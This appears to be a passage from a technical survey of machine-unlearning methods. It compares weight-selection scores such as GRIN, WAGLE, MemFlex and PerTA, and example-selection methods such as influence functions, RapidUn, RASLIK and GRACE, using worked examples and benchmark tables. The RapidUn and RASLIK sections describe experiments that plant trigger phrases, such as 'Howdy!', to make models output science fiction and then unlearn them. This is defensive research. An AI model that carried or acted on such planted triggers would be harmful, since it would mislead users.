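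The table shows both versions of the squared ratio for the four invented weights from the previous section. Both are calculated using the squared gradients as the Fisher information and assuming that the forget set is 10% of the training data.

| Weight | Plain ratio | Squared ratio, forget to retain | Squared ratio, forget to all data (SSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 7.4 |
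| C | 100 | 10,000 | 9.99 |
| D | 200 | 40,000 | 10.0 |

All three columns give the order D, C, B, A. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so a mask that keeps the top $p$ per cent would be the same with squared average gradients as with absolute ones, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Squaring matters if it happens before averaging, or if the method uses the size of the score as well as its rank.

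SSD's ratio has a ceiling because the forget set is part of the denominator. If the forget set is 10% of the data, the ratio cannot exceed 10, so C and the nearly inert D get almost the same score. This ceiling partly serves the same purpose as $\epsilon$ in GRIN. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, SSD would leave A unchanged, shrink B to about 14% of its value and shrink C and D to about 10%. First-order gradients are a poor guide to the effects of such large changes. The changes also always move the weight towards zero, which may not be the direction that raises the forget loss.

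Foster and colleagues reported that SSD, which does not retrain the model, was competitive with methods that do. In *RAZOR*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) say that SSD erases strongly, but they criticise the amount of computation it needs and its loss of utility on complex datasets. They are promoting a rival method, and their complaint about computation is hard to reconcile with the diagonal approximation, which needs only ordinary gradients.

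SalUn, which Fan and colleagues also proposed in 2023, drops the comparison altogether. Its mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |G_{f,i}| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ typically at the median, so that half of the weights remain trainable. For classifiers, the fine-tuning then teaches the model random labels for the forget set. This is the forget-gradient baseline of the previous section, which picks A and B. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, accept that this kind of selection narrowed the gap to exact retraining outside language models, but consider its value for language models unproven. According to Ranjan and colleagues, SalUn preserves utility well but forgets incompletely, because ranking by the forget gradient alone is too conservative. That explanation seems backwards. Ignoring the retain gradient admits weights like A, which produce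 the most forgetting and the most damage.

### WAGLE's correction for the retain loss

WAGLE, GRIN's main rival, is a method for language models. Jia and colleagues start from a thought experiment. Put a factor slightly different from 1 in front of one weight, let the model adjust so that it again minimises the retain loss, and see how much the forget loss has changed. After a first-order approximation, the score is

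$$S_i \propto \theta_i\, G_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, G_{r,i}\, G_{f,i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight's value. The first term estimates how the forget loss responds to scaling the weight, and it matches a score that researchers use for pruning (deleting weights to make a network smaller). The second corrects for the adjustment to the retain loss. The constant $\gamma$, unrelated to SalUn's threshold, stands in for the curvature of the retain loss, which WAGLE assumes to be the same for every weight. The method ranks weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and trains only those at the top.

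The derivation depends heavily on its approximations. If a weight were multiplied by a factor of 1.01, minimising the retain loss exactly would divide the weight by 1.01 and restore the original model. The forget loss would then not change, and every score would be zero.

The choice of $\gamma$ is even more important. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the correction by a million. For a weight of 0.02, the correction then outweighs the first term as soon as the retain gradient exceeds $2\times10^{-8}$. Unless the retain gradients are extremely small, the ranking is therefore close to sorting by the product $|G_{f,i}|\,|G_{r,i}|$. The products for the four weights are 0.72, 0.05, 0.0001 and 0.000002, so they rank A, B, C, D. GRIN favors weights with small retain gradients, whereas WAGLE with this setting favors weights with large gradients on both sets.

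For detoxification and for removing the Harry Potter books, Jia and colleagues use values of $10^6$ and $10^4$. The correction then nearly disappears, and the score is roughly $|\theta_i G_{f,i}|$. So at either extreme, WAGLE does not favour weights that affect forgetting but hardly affect utility, though a reader might expect this from its stated aim.

It nevertheless did well in its own tests. The table gives average scores for forgetting and then utility after removing 10% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat. Higher is better for both, and the original model scores 0.245 for forgetting and 0.904 for utility.

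| Unlearning loss | All weights | Random mask | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Diff | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| NPO | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
| PO | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE does better than training all the weights in every row, but the margin is wide only for utility with NPO. The forgetting average also rewards forgetting too much. One of its four parts, called forget quality, compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set with its behaviour on the retain set, whereas TOFU's official measure compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. With NPO and WAGLE, the ROUGE score on the forget set fell to about 0.02, far below the 0.364 that Llama-2-7B scores before it is trained on text about the authors.

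The gains on WMDP were larger. With Grad-Diff, WAGLE raised Zephyr-7B-Beta's MMLU score from 44.6% to 55.3% (58.2% before unlearning) while accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 34.8% to 30.4%. With NPO, MMLU rose from 37.5% to 50.3% and cyber accuracy stayed at about 29%. However, the WMDP comparison includes no random mask, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right weights. WAGLE also benefited from a search for the best share of weights to train on each task, which isn't needed when training all the weights.

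That share is typically between 80 and 95%. When the mask selects this many weights for updating, ranking by the product mostly excludes weights that matter little to either set. Freezing those weights could still help, because the AdamW optimiser used here, like Adam, evens out step sizes across weights, so without a mask they would drift too. This mechanism is only a guess, but it would explain how a score that favours shared weights could protect utility.

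GRIN's tendency to select feed-forward weights on TOFU more likely comes from large forget gradients than from small retain gradients. WAGLE also selected an unusually large share of those weights, and its score is a product, so a small gradient cannot make it high.

### Direction and whole modules

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, use the sign information that GRIN discards. Their method, MemFlex, selects whole modules, such as one matrix in one layer, instead of single weights. Module $m$ is trainable if

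$$\cos\big(G_f^{(m)}, G_r^{(m)}\big) < \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \text{mean}\,|G_f^{(m)}| > \sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are thresholds. The first condition rejects modules in which the two sets pull the weights in similar directions, since raising the forget loss there would also raise the retain loss. The second rejects modules that hardly affect the forget set. The size of the retain gradient plays no part. To get the gradients, Tian and colleagues replace each answer with a random one and average over five such replacements.

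If the four invented weights formed one module and all their gradients were positive, the cosine would be 0.90. MemFlex would probably freeze the whole module, including B and C, which are good candidates for unlearning. If the retain gradient for weight A were $-0.9$ instead, the cosine would be $-0.78$ and all four weights would be trainable. MemFlex therefore detects the favourable case of opposing gradients, which GRIN misses, but one weight with large gradients can determine whether the rest of its module is trained.

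Tian and colleagues built a benchmark, KnowUnDo, to test whether unlearning methods can remove some facts about a subject and keep others. In the privacy part, the model should forget the email addresses, home addresses and parents of invented authors but remember their genres and awards. In the copyright part, the model should refuse to write sequels to 30 real books but still be able to discuss them. The models learned the material through LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

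With Llama-2-7B-chat on the privacy data, MemFlex forgot 83% of the private material and retained 82% of the public material. A baseline that is essentially Grad-Diff forgot 90% and retained 66%, so MemFlex forgot somewhat less but retained much more. On the copyright data, MemFlex did better on both measures. It forgot everything and retained 80%, while the baseline forgot 99.9% and retained 64%.

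These percentages measure how often the model's top prediction matches the stored answer. MemFlex looks worse on perplexity. Its perplexity on the forgotten answers exceeded ten billion, a sign of severe overshooting rather than ignorance. On the copyright material the model was supposed to keep, perplexity was about a million, even though most top predictions were still right.

Ranjan and colleagues apply a similar idea to layers and attention heads in vision models, a head being one of several parallel units in an attention layer. Their method, RAZOR, scores each component $l$ by

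$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert G_f^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert\theta^{(l)}\rVert + \epsilon}\,\big(1 - \cos(G_f^{(l)}, G_r^{(l)})\big)^{\alpha}$$

Ranjan and colleagues call RAZOR's score "ratio-aware", but its denominator is the size of the component's weights, and the retain gradient affects the score only through its direction. RAZOR edits the components that score above a threshold, then adds more, recomputing the scores each time, until the model has forgotten enough. Ranjan and colleagues report accurate forgetting and better retention than earlier methods on vision and image-generation models, including after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision.

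### Freezing the weights that both sets need

*GRAIL* works on individual weights and chooses which ones to freeze. In each layer, it finds the 10% of weights with the largest gradients on the material to forget and the 10% with the largest gradients on the material to keep, then freezes those that appear in both groups. It handles privacy and copyright together, and also freezes weights that are in the top 20% for retention in both domains. All other weights can change.

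Within a domain, the two groups of weights had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one group) of up to 0.61. If the groups are equal in size, they share about three-quarters of their weights at that similarity, and about half at 0.34, the highest similarity between privacy and copyright. The weights with the largest forget gradients are therefore mostly ones that are also important for the retained material, at least when the two kinds of material are this similar.

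Freezing the overlap would exclude weight A, as GRIN does. GRIN and GRAIL disagree about a weight with a tiny forget gradient and a large retain gradient. GRIN gives it the lowest priority, whereas GRAIL's first rule leaves it free to change because it matters to only one set. This is fairly safe with plain gradient steps, since the forget loss barely moves such a weight and the retain loss holds it in place. The argument is weaker for Adam, whose step sizes are more even across weights.

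An ablation in *GRAIL* tests the two rules on Llama-2-7B-chat, again with LoRA. The table gives the percentages forgotten and retained.

| What the method freezes | Privacy | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 / 75.2 | 99.95 / 78.1 |
| Weights shared by forgetting and retention | 91.1 / 78.7 | 96.5 / 92.2 |
| Weights shared by retention in both domains | 94.6 / 72.8 | 98.8 / 89.7 |
| Both groups | 90.7 / 85.3 | 98.8 / 93.9 |

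Freezing the weights shared by forgetting and retention improved retention in both domains but reduced forgetting by about three percentage points in each. Adding the second rule helped privacy most, although by itself it slightly reduced privacy retention. In the same comparison, MemFlex scored 94.4 and 72.8 on privacy and 98.2 and 89.0 on copyright. Its choice of modules therefore helped with copyright but was no better than freezing nothing on privacy.

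### Rescaling every weight instead of cutting

PerTA, the method with which Cai and colleagues subtract the effect of training on the forget set, has no mask at all. In full, its scaling factor for each weight is

$$w_i = \frac{|G_{f,i}| + \epsilon}{|G_{f,i}| + |G_{r,i}| + 2\epsilon} = \frac{1}{1 + r_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|G_{r,i}| + \epsilon}{|G_{f,i}| + \epsilon}$$

They call $r_i$ the retain-forget ratio. A second version squares the gradients, which gives roughly $1/(1+r_i^2)$ and pushes the factors closer to 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues describe this as a Fisher approximation, but the last step of their derivation replaces the average of the squared gradients with the square of the average gradient. The squared version therefore has the same cancellation problem as GRIN, which true Fisher information would avoid.

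Without the small constants, $r_i$ is the reciprocal of GRIN's score $s_i$, and

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{1+s_i}$$

A score of 1 gives a factor of 0.5 and a score of 4 gives 0.8. Because the factor always rises with the score, a cut-off on it would produce exactly GRIN's mask. The constants spoil the match only slightly. If both methods used the same $\epsilon$, then

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i} = s_i + \frac{\epsilon}{|G_{r,i}|+\epsilon}$$

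and the extra term matters only for weights with very small retain gradients. In the extreme case, a weight with two zero gradients has a GRIN score of 0 but a PerTA factor of 0.5.

PerTA's results are therefore indirect evidence about GRIN's ordering of the weights, but they are little help in choosing GRIN's cutoff. The objections to ignoring signs apply equally to both methods. PerTA uses the value of the ratio, so doubling the retain loss would lower its factor from 0.5 to 0.33 for a weight with a score of 1. GRIN's mask would stay the same because it depends only on the ranking.

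For the invented weights A to D, the factors are 0.47, 0.83, 0.99 and 0.995. With squared gradients, they are 0.44, 0.96 and almost exactly 1 for both C and D. Suppose that, before scaling, every weight would move by one unit in the direction that raises the forget loss. With the unsquared factors, the forget loss would rise by 0.91 and the retain loss by up to 0.51. With a hard mask that selects only B and C, the corresponding figures would be 0.60 and 0.10. The soft factors raise the forget loss more, but they can also raise the retain loss five times as much. More than four-fifths of that rise in retain loss comes from A, whose movement they only halve.

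Cai and colleagues tested PerTA mainly on small Llama models. The table shows the results of removing 10% of the TOFU authors from a model with one billion weights. Forget quality is a p-value, converted from the logarithms they reported. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word, given the answer's opening.

| Model or method | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set |
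|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $4\times10^{-22}$ | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
| Full subtraction | $3\times10^{-13}$ | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Half of it, for every weight | 0.002 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA, absolute gradients | 0.078 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | 0.021 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |

Only the version with absolute gradients passes TOFU's threshold of 0.05. Both versions are much better than full subtraction, but most of the improvement in utility comes from subtracting less. Halving the change for every weight retains at least as much utility as PerTA. Using gradients improves forgetting at about the same utility, though some of that improvement could come from a slightly stronger change overall. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen constant works reasonably well, although the result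 is sensitive to the choice.

The utility column also does not show PerTA's serious loss in extraction strength on the retained authors, which is below 0.3, compared with 0.746 for the retrained model. This loss would be expected if weights like A still move about half as far as under full subtraction.

Results on other models and data were mixed. When Cai and colleagues removed 5% of the authors from a model with eight billion weights, the version with absolute gradients kept an extraction strength of 0.88 on the retain set, against 0.99 for retraining, but its forget quality was only about 0.00003. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles, the squared version cut the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles from 0.644 to 0.385, fairly close to the retrained model's 0.328. The score for the retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.464, whereas full subtraction reduced it to almost zero.

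### The choices compared

The methods differ mainly in whether they use squared or absolute gradients, whether they use the gradients' signs, whether they cut or rescale weights, and whether they treat weights individually or in groups.

| Method | Gradient size | Signs | Use of the score | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIN | Absolute | Discarded | Hard mask | Weight |
| SSD | Squared | Discarded | Threshold, then graded shrinking | Weight |
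| SalUn | Absolute, forget set only | Discarded | Hard mask | Weight |
| WAGLE | Absolute value of the whole score | Matter only when its two terms are of similar size | Hard mask | Weight |
| MemFlex | Mean absolute, forget set only | Used | Hard mask | Module |
| GRAIL | Absolute on each example | Discarded | Hard mask | Weight |
| PerTA | Absolute or squared | Discarded | Soft factor | Weight |
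| RAZOR | Square root of summed squares | Used | Threshold, then gradual additions | Layer or head |

Few published comparisons change one choice at a time. For instance, *GRAIL* attributes its advantage over MemFlex to working with single weights, but it also discards the signs and uses a different selection rule. A method that combined single weights with signs might do better than either.

The clearest evidence concerns the exponent $\tau$, which Cai and colleagues varied after replacing $|G_f|$ and $|G_r|$ in their factor with $|G_f|^\tau$ and $|G_r|^\tau$. Neither absolute gradients ($\tau = 1$) nor squared gradients ($\tau = 2$) were consistently better. Squared gradients gave higher forget quality when removing 5% of the authors (0.46 against 0.22), but absolute gradients gave higher forget quality when removing 1% or 10%. Squared gradients preserved slightly more of the retained material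 in all three cases.

Raising $\tau$ further makes the soft factor behave more like a hard mask that changes a weight only if its forget gradient is larger than its retain gradient. When removing 10% of the authors, going from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 8$ improved retention, raising extraction strength on the retain set from 0.27 to 0.49, but forget quality fell from 0.078 to about $2\times10^{-10}$. This trade-off may be milder in GRIN, because PerTA applies only one fixed subtraction, whereas GRIN then fine-tunes the weights that its mask leaves free, which can recover some of the lost forgetting.

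## Choosing which training examples to use

GRIN averages gradients over a forget set and a retain set that someone else has supplied, and does not rank training examples. The other weight-selection scores also need both sets in advance. But an unlearning request may consist of one unwanted answer or a handful of examples. Someone then has to decide, based on data influence, which documents belong in each set and whether some deserve more emphasis than others.

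### Influence functions and gradient dot products

An influence function estimates how a model would differ if one training example had been missing, without training the model again. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, set out the standard derivation (this is a different group from the one behind SalUn). Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $N$ training examples. Now give example $x$ slightly more weight in that average. The minimum shifts, and the rate at which the weights move is

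$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -H^{-1} g_x$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, with one entry per weight. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a gradient into a shift in the weights at the minimum. For a gradient of a given size, this shift is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

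Removing $x$ lowers its weight in the average by $1/N$. If $g_t$ is the gradient on some target question, the loss on that question changes by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_t^\top H^{-1} g_x$$

A positive value means that $x$ helped the model answer the target question. (Fan and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign and no $1/N$, and describe it as the effect of removing $x$. It is really the effect of giving $x$ more weight.)

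The cheaper alternative is the gradient dot product, which leaves out the Hessian:

$$g_t \cdot g_x = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, g_{x,i}$$

To first order, one small training step on $x$ lowers the target loss by the step size times the dot product of two gradients, that of the loss on $x$ and that of the target loss. Dividing this dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which does not depend on their size.

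The table compares three invented training examples for a hypothetical model with two weights, whose curvatures are 4 and 0.5. The model's gradient on the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre is $(2, 1)$.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | $g_t^\top H^{-1} g_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Q | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| R | $(-3, 1)$ | −5 | −0.71 | 0.5 |

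The dot product ranks P above Q, but the influence function rates Q four times as important as P, because Q affects the weight along which the loss is flatter. With 1,000 training examples, removing Q would raise the loss on the Carmen question by about 0.002.

R is unusual because taking a training step on it and retraining without it would both make the answer about Carmen less likely. This can happen because the dot product describes a single step from the current weights, while the influence function describes a move to a new minimum. The dot product is arguably more relevant for choosing examples to use in a short unlearning run, but it can have the wrong sign for finding the examples that taught the model about Carmen.

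### Why both are difficult to use on large models

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Approximations avoid writing it out in full, but Fan and colleagues consider even those too computationally demanding for large networks. The dot product needs only one gradient per example, but storing the gradients of TOFU's 4,000 questions at 16 bits per number would still take about 56 terabytes.

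The influence estimate can be inaccurate too, because its derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, and that training has reached the exact minimum. A deep network's loss also has flat directions and directions that curve downwards. If the second curvature in the example were 0.005 instead of 0.5, Q's influence would be 200, and if it were −0.5, Q's influence would be −2. A common remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature. In the example, a constant above 3 puts P ahead of Q again, so heavy damping restores the dot product's ranking.

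Fan and colleagues report that Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2021 that influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks. The functions' accuracy varied with the network's depth, width and regularisation, among other things. Later papers have challenged those findings, and the question is still open. The dot product avoids the unstable inverse, but it describes the model's behaviour only at one set of weights, after training has shrunk many of the gradients.

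### Weighting a given forget set

IMU uses the full influence formula but applies it only to the last layer. Fan and colleagues treat the output of the earlier layers as fixed data, which makes the last layer an ordinary linear classifier with a convex loss. They score each forget example by its estimated effect on the loss over the whole forget set. They then run gradient ascent on the examples that help the model on that set, weighting each by the square root of its score's absolute value. IMU does not use a retain set.

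When Fan and colleagues made ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on the other classes was 97.7% with IMU, 91.6% with NPO and 75.9% with plain gradient ascent. In a separate test, using only the most influential 5% of the images to be forgotten raised this accuracy from 97.9% to 99.8%, and the model still forgot the class completely.

IMU's result on a language model is less clear. Fan and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 5% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. IMU kept a utility of 0.33, compared with 0.28 for NPO, 0.35 for SimNPO (a variant of NPO without a reference model) and zero for gradient ascent. The average probability of the forgotten answers was 0.09 with IMU and 0.17 with SimNPO, so IMU produced somewhat more forgetting than SimNPO at slightly lower utility. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that influence is harder to estimate accurately in this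 model than in their image models.

Their explanation of IMU's stability also doesn't depend on choosing the right examples. They argue that the model moves less than it does under gradient ascent because the weights of the examples lie between 0 and 1. A lower learning rate would have the same effect.

RapidUn avoids this ambiguity by giving its example weights an average of one. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, start with a small forget set and a retain set three times as large. They estimate influence with RapidIn, a method based on compressed gradients, for every pair of examples in the two sets. For forget example $i$, $FF_i$ is its average influence on the forget set and $FR_i$ its average influence on the retain set. The basic score is

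$$S_{f,i} = FF_i - FR_i$$

An example gets a high score if unlearning it should also weaken the other forget examples without harming the retained ones. Similarly, a retain example's score is its average influence on the retain set minus its average influence on the forget set. In the experiments with planted triggers described below, Zhao and colleagues subtract further terms computed from the answer tokens alone. One of these is another version of $FF_i$, and subtracting it, as the formula is printed, would work against the first term.

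To turn scores into weights, the method subtracts the median score, divides by a robust measure of spread and by a smoothing constant, and takes the exponential. It limits the result to between 0.2 and 3, then rescales the weights to average one. The smoothing constant for forget examples is 0.7, so an example only 0.77 units of spread above the median reaches the upper limit. Many examples probably end up at one limit or the other. The weights then stay fixed during training, which uses a method similar to Grad-Diff and updates only small LoRA matrices.

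Zhao and colleagues tested this by inserting trigger phrases into about 10% of the training instructions and replacing the answers to those instructions with irrelevant science fiction. The forget set contained only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples. The attack rate in the table is the share of triggered prompts that still produce the planted behaviour. Perplexity is measured on clean text, and lower is better for both.

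| Method | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | Llama-3-8B: attack rate | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Mistral-7B: attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50.5 | 0.844 | 43.5 | 0.625 |
| Equal weights | 45.3 | 0.253 | 49.0 | 0.384 |
| Weights based on loss (LoReUn) | 44.9 | 0.214 | 46.9 | 0.414 |
| RapidUn | 44.6 | 0.153 | 46.9 | 0.224 |
| Retrained on clean data | 30.6 | 0.050 | 19.7 | 0.030 |

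RapidUn's main benefit here is better forgetting. Compared with equal weights, it lowers perplexity by less than one point on Llama and about two points on Mistral. The retrained models do much better on both measures, but they had access to all the clean training data.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set from 10 to 80 examples, using three random seeds. With 10 examples, the attack rate was 0.24 for RapidUn, 0.31 for LoReUn and 0.39 for equal weights, at comparable perplexity. RapidUn stayed ahead as the set grew, but its advantage was largest with 10 examples. This makes sense because one unhelpful example distorts an average of 10 more than an average of 80. In a separate three-seed study with the usual 40 or so examples, RapidUn's attack rate was 0.10 lower than that of equal weights, compared with 0.15 lower with 10 examples.

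Most of the improvement comes from how examples influence others in their own set. When Zhao and colleagues used only the influence of forget examples on each other and of retain examples on each other, the attack rate on Llama fell from 0.253 to 0.163. Adding the influences between the two sets lowered it only to 0.153, a drop similar to the variation between seeds of about 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues report that RapidUn reached a forget quality of 0.53 and a utility of 0.52 on TOFU when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.13 and 0.37. The closest competitor, BalDRO-DV, scored 0.52 and 0.51, so on this benchmark RapidUn did about as well as a recent method that uses no influence estimates.

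### Finding the two sets in a larger corpus

IMU and RapidUn need someone to supply the forget set. RASLIK (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*) instead starts from an unwanted output and searches the training data for both a forget set and a retain set. It measures the cosine similarity between the gradient on that output and the gradient on each training example, which the paper calls a linearised influence kernel. Examples with high similarity go into the forget set, and those with the most negative similarity go into the retain set. Of the three invented examples, RASLIK would choose P first for the forget set and R first for the retain set. A training step on R raises the loss on the Carmen question, so the retain term would help with the forgetting.

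To reduce the computation this takes, RASLIK draws $k$ random vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s and takes the dot product of each with the gradient. After shuffling and rescaling, the $k$ results form a short "sketch" of the gradient. The dot product of two sketches approximates the cosine similarity of the full gradients, with an error that shrinks as $k$ grows. RASLIK finds the retain examples by reversing the sign of the target's sketch, without recomputing anything. The search compares the target with every training example, so its time grows in proportion to the corpus, although Liu and colleagues claim that it is sublinear. RASLIK also requires computing a gradient for every example before the search.

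Liu and colleagues argue that the random error is itself an advantage. With exact similarities, a tiny change in the target's gradient can push an example across the threshold and out of the forget set. They prove, under assumptions about how many examples lie near the threshold, that random sketches make the updates less variable. However, RASLIK draws the random vectors only once, and for any single draw the threshold is as sharp as it is with exact similarities.

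They tested the method on OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B with two kinds of unwanted data. One is 5,000 examples in which the word "Howdy!" triggers science fiction, mixed with 52,000 ordinary instructions. The other is 2,000 questions about a virtual world among 20,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives ROUGE scores after unlearning with Grad-Diff, first on the forgotten material (lower is better) and then on the retained material (higher is better). "True labels" means that they chose the examples to forget and retain knowing which ones were unwanted.

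| Selection | OLMo, trigger | OLMo, virtual world | Pythia, trigger | Pythia, virtual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.569 / 0.844 | 0.174 / 0.264 | 0.162 / 0.274 | 0.440 / 0.506 |
| Text similarity | 0.236 / 0.485 | 0.193 / 0.282 | 0.092 / 0.149 | 0.421 / 0.485 |
| True labels | 0.239 / 0.418 | 0.201 / 0.299 | 0.103 / 0.207 | 0.080 / 0.468 |
| RASLIK | 0.272 / 0.555 | 0.176 / 0.272 | 0.084 / 0.166 | 0.098 / 0.476 |

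Liu and colleagues conclude that RASLIK outperforms even using the true labels. They ran eight comparisons, including those with a second unlearning loss, and RASLIK was better on both measures in only one. In the other seven, it gained on one measure and lost on the other. Their conclusion depends on a combined distance from perfect forgetting and retention, adjusted for the spread of the methods being compared. That distance is hard to trust because, for Pythia on the virtual-world data, it ranks random selection first even though it left most of the unwanted knowledge in place.

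The results are also noisy. Liu and colleagues give the retention score for true-label selection with Pythia on the trigger data as 0.207 in one table and 0.147 in another. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than this 0.06 gap.

One ablation keeps RASLIK's forget set but draws the retain set at random. The full method was better on both measures in four of the eight comparisons, including the one with OLMo, Grad-Diff and the trigger data, where retention was 0.555, compared with 0.511 for the random retain set. This is modest evidence that the choice of retain set matters.

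### GRACE: covering a direction without repetition

Ranking by similarity can fill the forget set with near-duplicates. GRACE, from Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tries to avoid this. It averages the gradients of 10 or 20 seed examples to get a forget direction, and takes the training examples whose gradients are most similar to it. This first pool is four times as large as the forget set should be. GRACE then picks from the pool by non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which works as follows:

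1. Pick the example whose gradient best matches the forget direction.
2. Find the best approximation to the forget direction using the chosen gradients, allowing no negative multiples.
3. Subtract the approximation, and pick the next example to match what remains.

Suppose the forget direction is $(1, 1)$ and the candidates are U $= (1, 0.6)$, V $= (1, 0.55)$ and W $= (0.2, 1)$. Their cosine similarities to the forget direction are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.83, so ranking by similarity would select U and V. GRACE also takes U first, which leaves a remainder of about $(-0.18, 0.29)$. V points slightly away from this remainder, so GRACE takes W second. Adding 0.91 of U to 0.45 of W reproduces the forget direction, whereas V would add almost nothing to U.

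For the retain set, GRACE discards the whole pool and removes the forget direction $g_f$ from every remaining gradient:

$$g_x^{\perp} = g_x - \frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\, g_f$$

GRACE groups these projected gradients into 10 or 20 clusters and picks 10 examples from each by matching pursuit, this time with the cluster's centre as the target. Clustering prevents a common kind of text from taking up most of the retain set. RASLIK selects retain examples that oppose the forget direction, whereas GRACE selects a varied sample of those unrelated to it.

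This does not fully exclude content aligned with the forget direction, although Bushipaka and colleagues say that it does so structurally. The gradients $(1, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$ have the same projection, $(1, -1)$, so GRACE treats them identically at this stage. But training uses the whole gradient, so a step on the second example would partly restore the material to be forgotten. Discarding the pool removes the worst such cases, but it also removes the closest legitimate neighbours of the forgotten material, which may most need protection. Bushipaka and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which including neighbouring examples in the retain set improved utility.

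The experiments mixed 100 Harry Potter examples with 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions with 20,000 medical ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 82% of the biosecurity examples that were not already seeds, compared with 62% for RASLIK and 56% for text similarity. For Harry Potter, GRACE found 47%, RASLIK 29% and text similarity 48%. Harry Potter text has a distinctive vocabulary, which is probably why text similarity did about as well as GRACE.

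The next table gives utility after unlearning, averaged over the two datasets. The RMU method disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Diff | Text similarity | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| | RASLIK | 0.300 | 0.105 |
| | GRACE | 0.460 | 0.235 |
| NPO | Text similarity | 0.490 | 0.445 |
| | RASLIK | 0.365 | 0.325 |
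| | GRACE | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| SimNPO | Text similarity | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| | RASLIK | 0.460 | 0.390 |
| | GRACE | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| RMU | Text similarity | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| | RASLIK | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| | GRACE | 0.265 | 0.305 |

GRACE beat RASLIK in all eight cases and text similarity in six. The improvement with Grad-Diff on Llama is large compared with the standard deviations of about 0.05. Most of the other improvements are not, because the deviations for NPO and RMU are often above 0.1. RASLIK does worse here than in its own paper, scoring below simple text similarity in five of the eight cases. The experiments include neither random selection nor the true labels, so they don't show how much room for improvement remains.

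Forget quality differed by at most 0.012 between selections for any unlearning method. Bushipaka and colleagues take this to mean that all the selections forget equally well. However, their measure, one minus the harmonic mean of ROUGE and answer probability, is close to 1 whenever either value is close to zero. A model with a ROUGE of 0.4 and a probability of 0.01 would score 0.98. When language models judged the answers, text similarity ranked best at avoiding leaks of the forgotten material and GRACE ranked worst. Some of GRACE's higher utility may therefore come from slightly weaker forgetting.

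Swapping the sets between methods gives a rough idea of where GRACE's advantage comes from. With SimNPO on Llama, replacing GRACE's forget set with RASLIK's lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.55 on the biosecurity data and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter. Leaving out the projection raised utility slightly but lowered forget quality from 0.95 to 0.91 on the biosecurity data and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter. This drop fits the projection's purpose, which is to keep the retain set from reteaching the model the forgotten material.

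### Choosing tokens instead of examples

Even a well-chosen example contains words the model should not forget. In "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words reveal anything about Carmen Montenegro. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) proposes Selective Unlearning, which applies the forgetting loss only to selected tokens. The method trains one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set alone. If the two assistants give a token very different probabilities, that token probably carries information specific to the forget set, so the method unlearns it along with nearby tokens to catch whole phrases.

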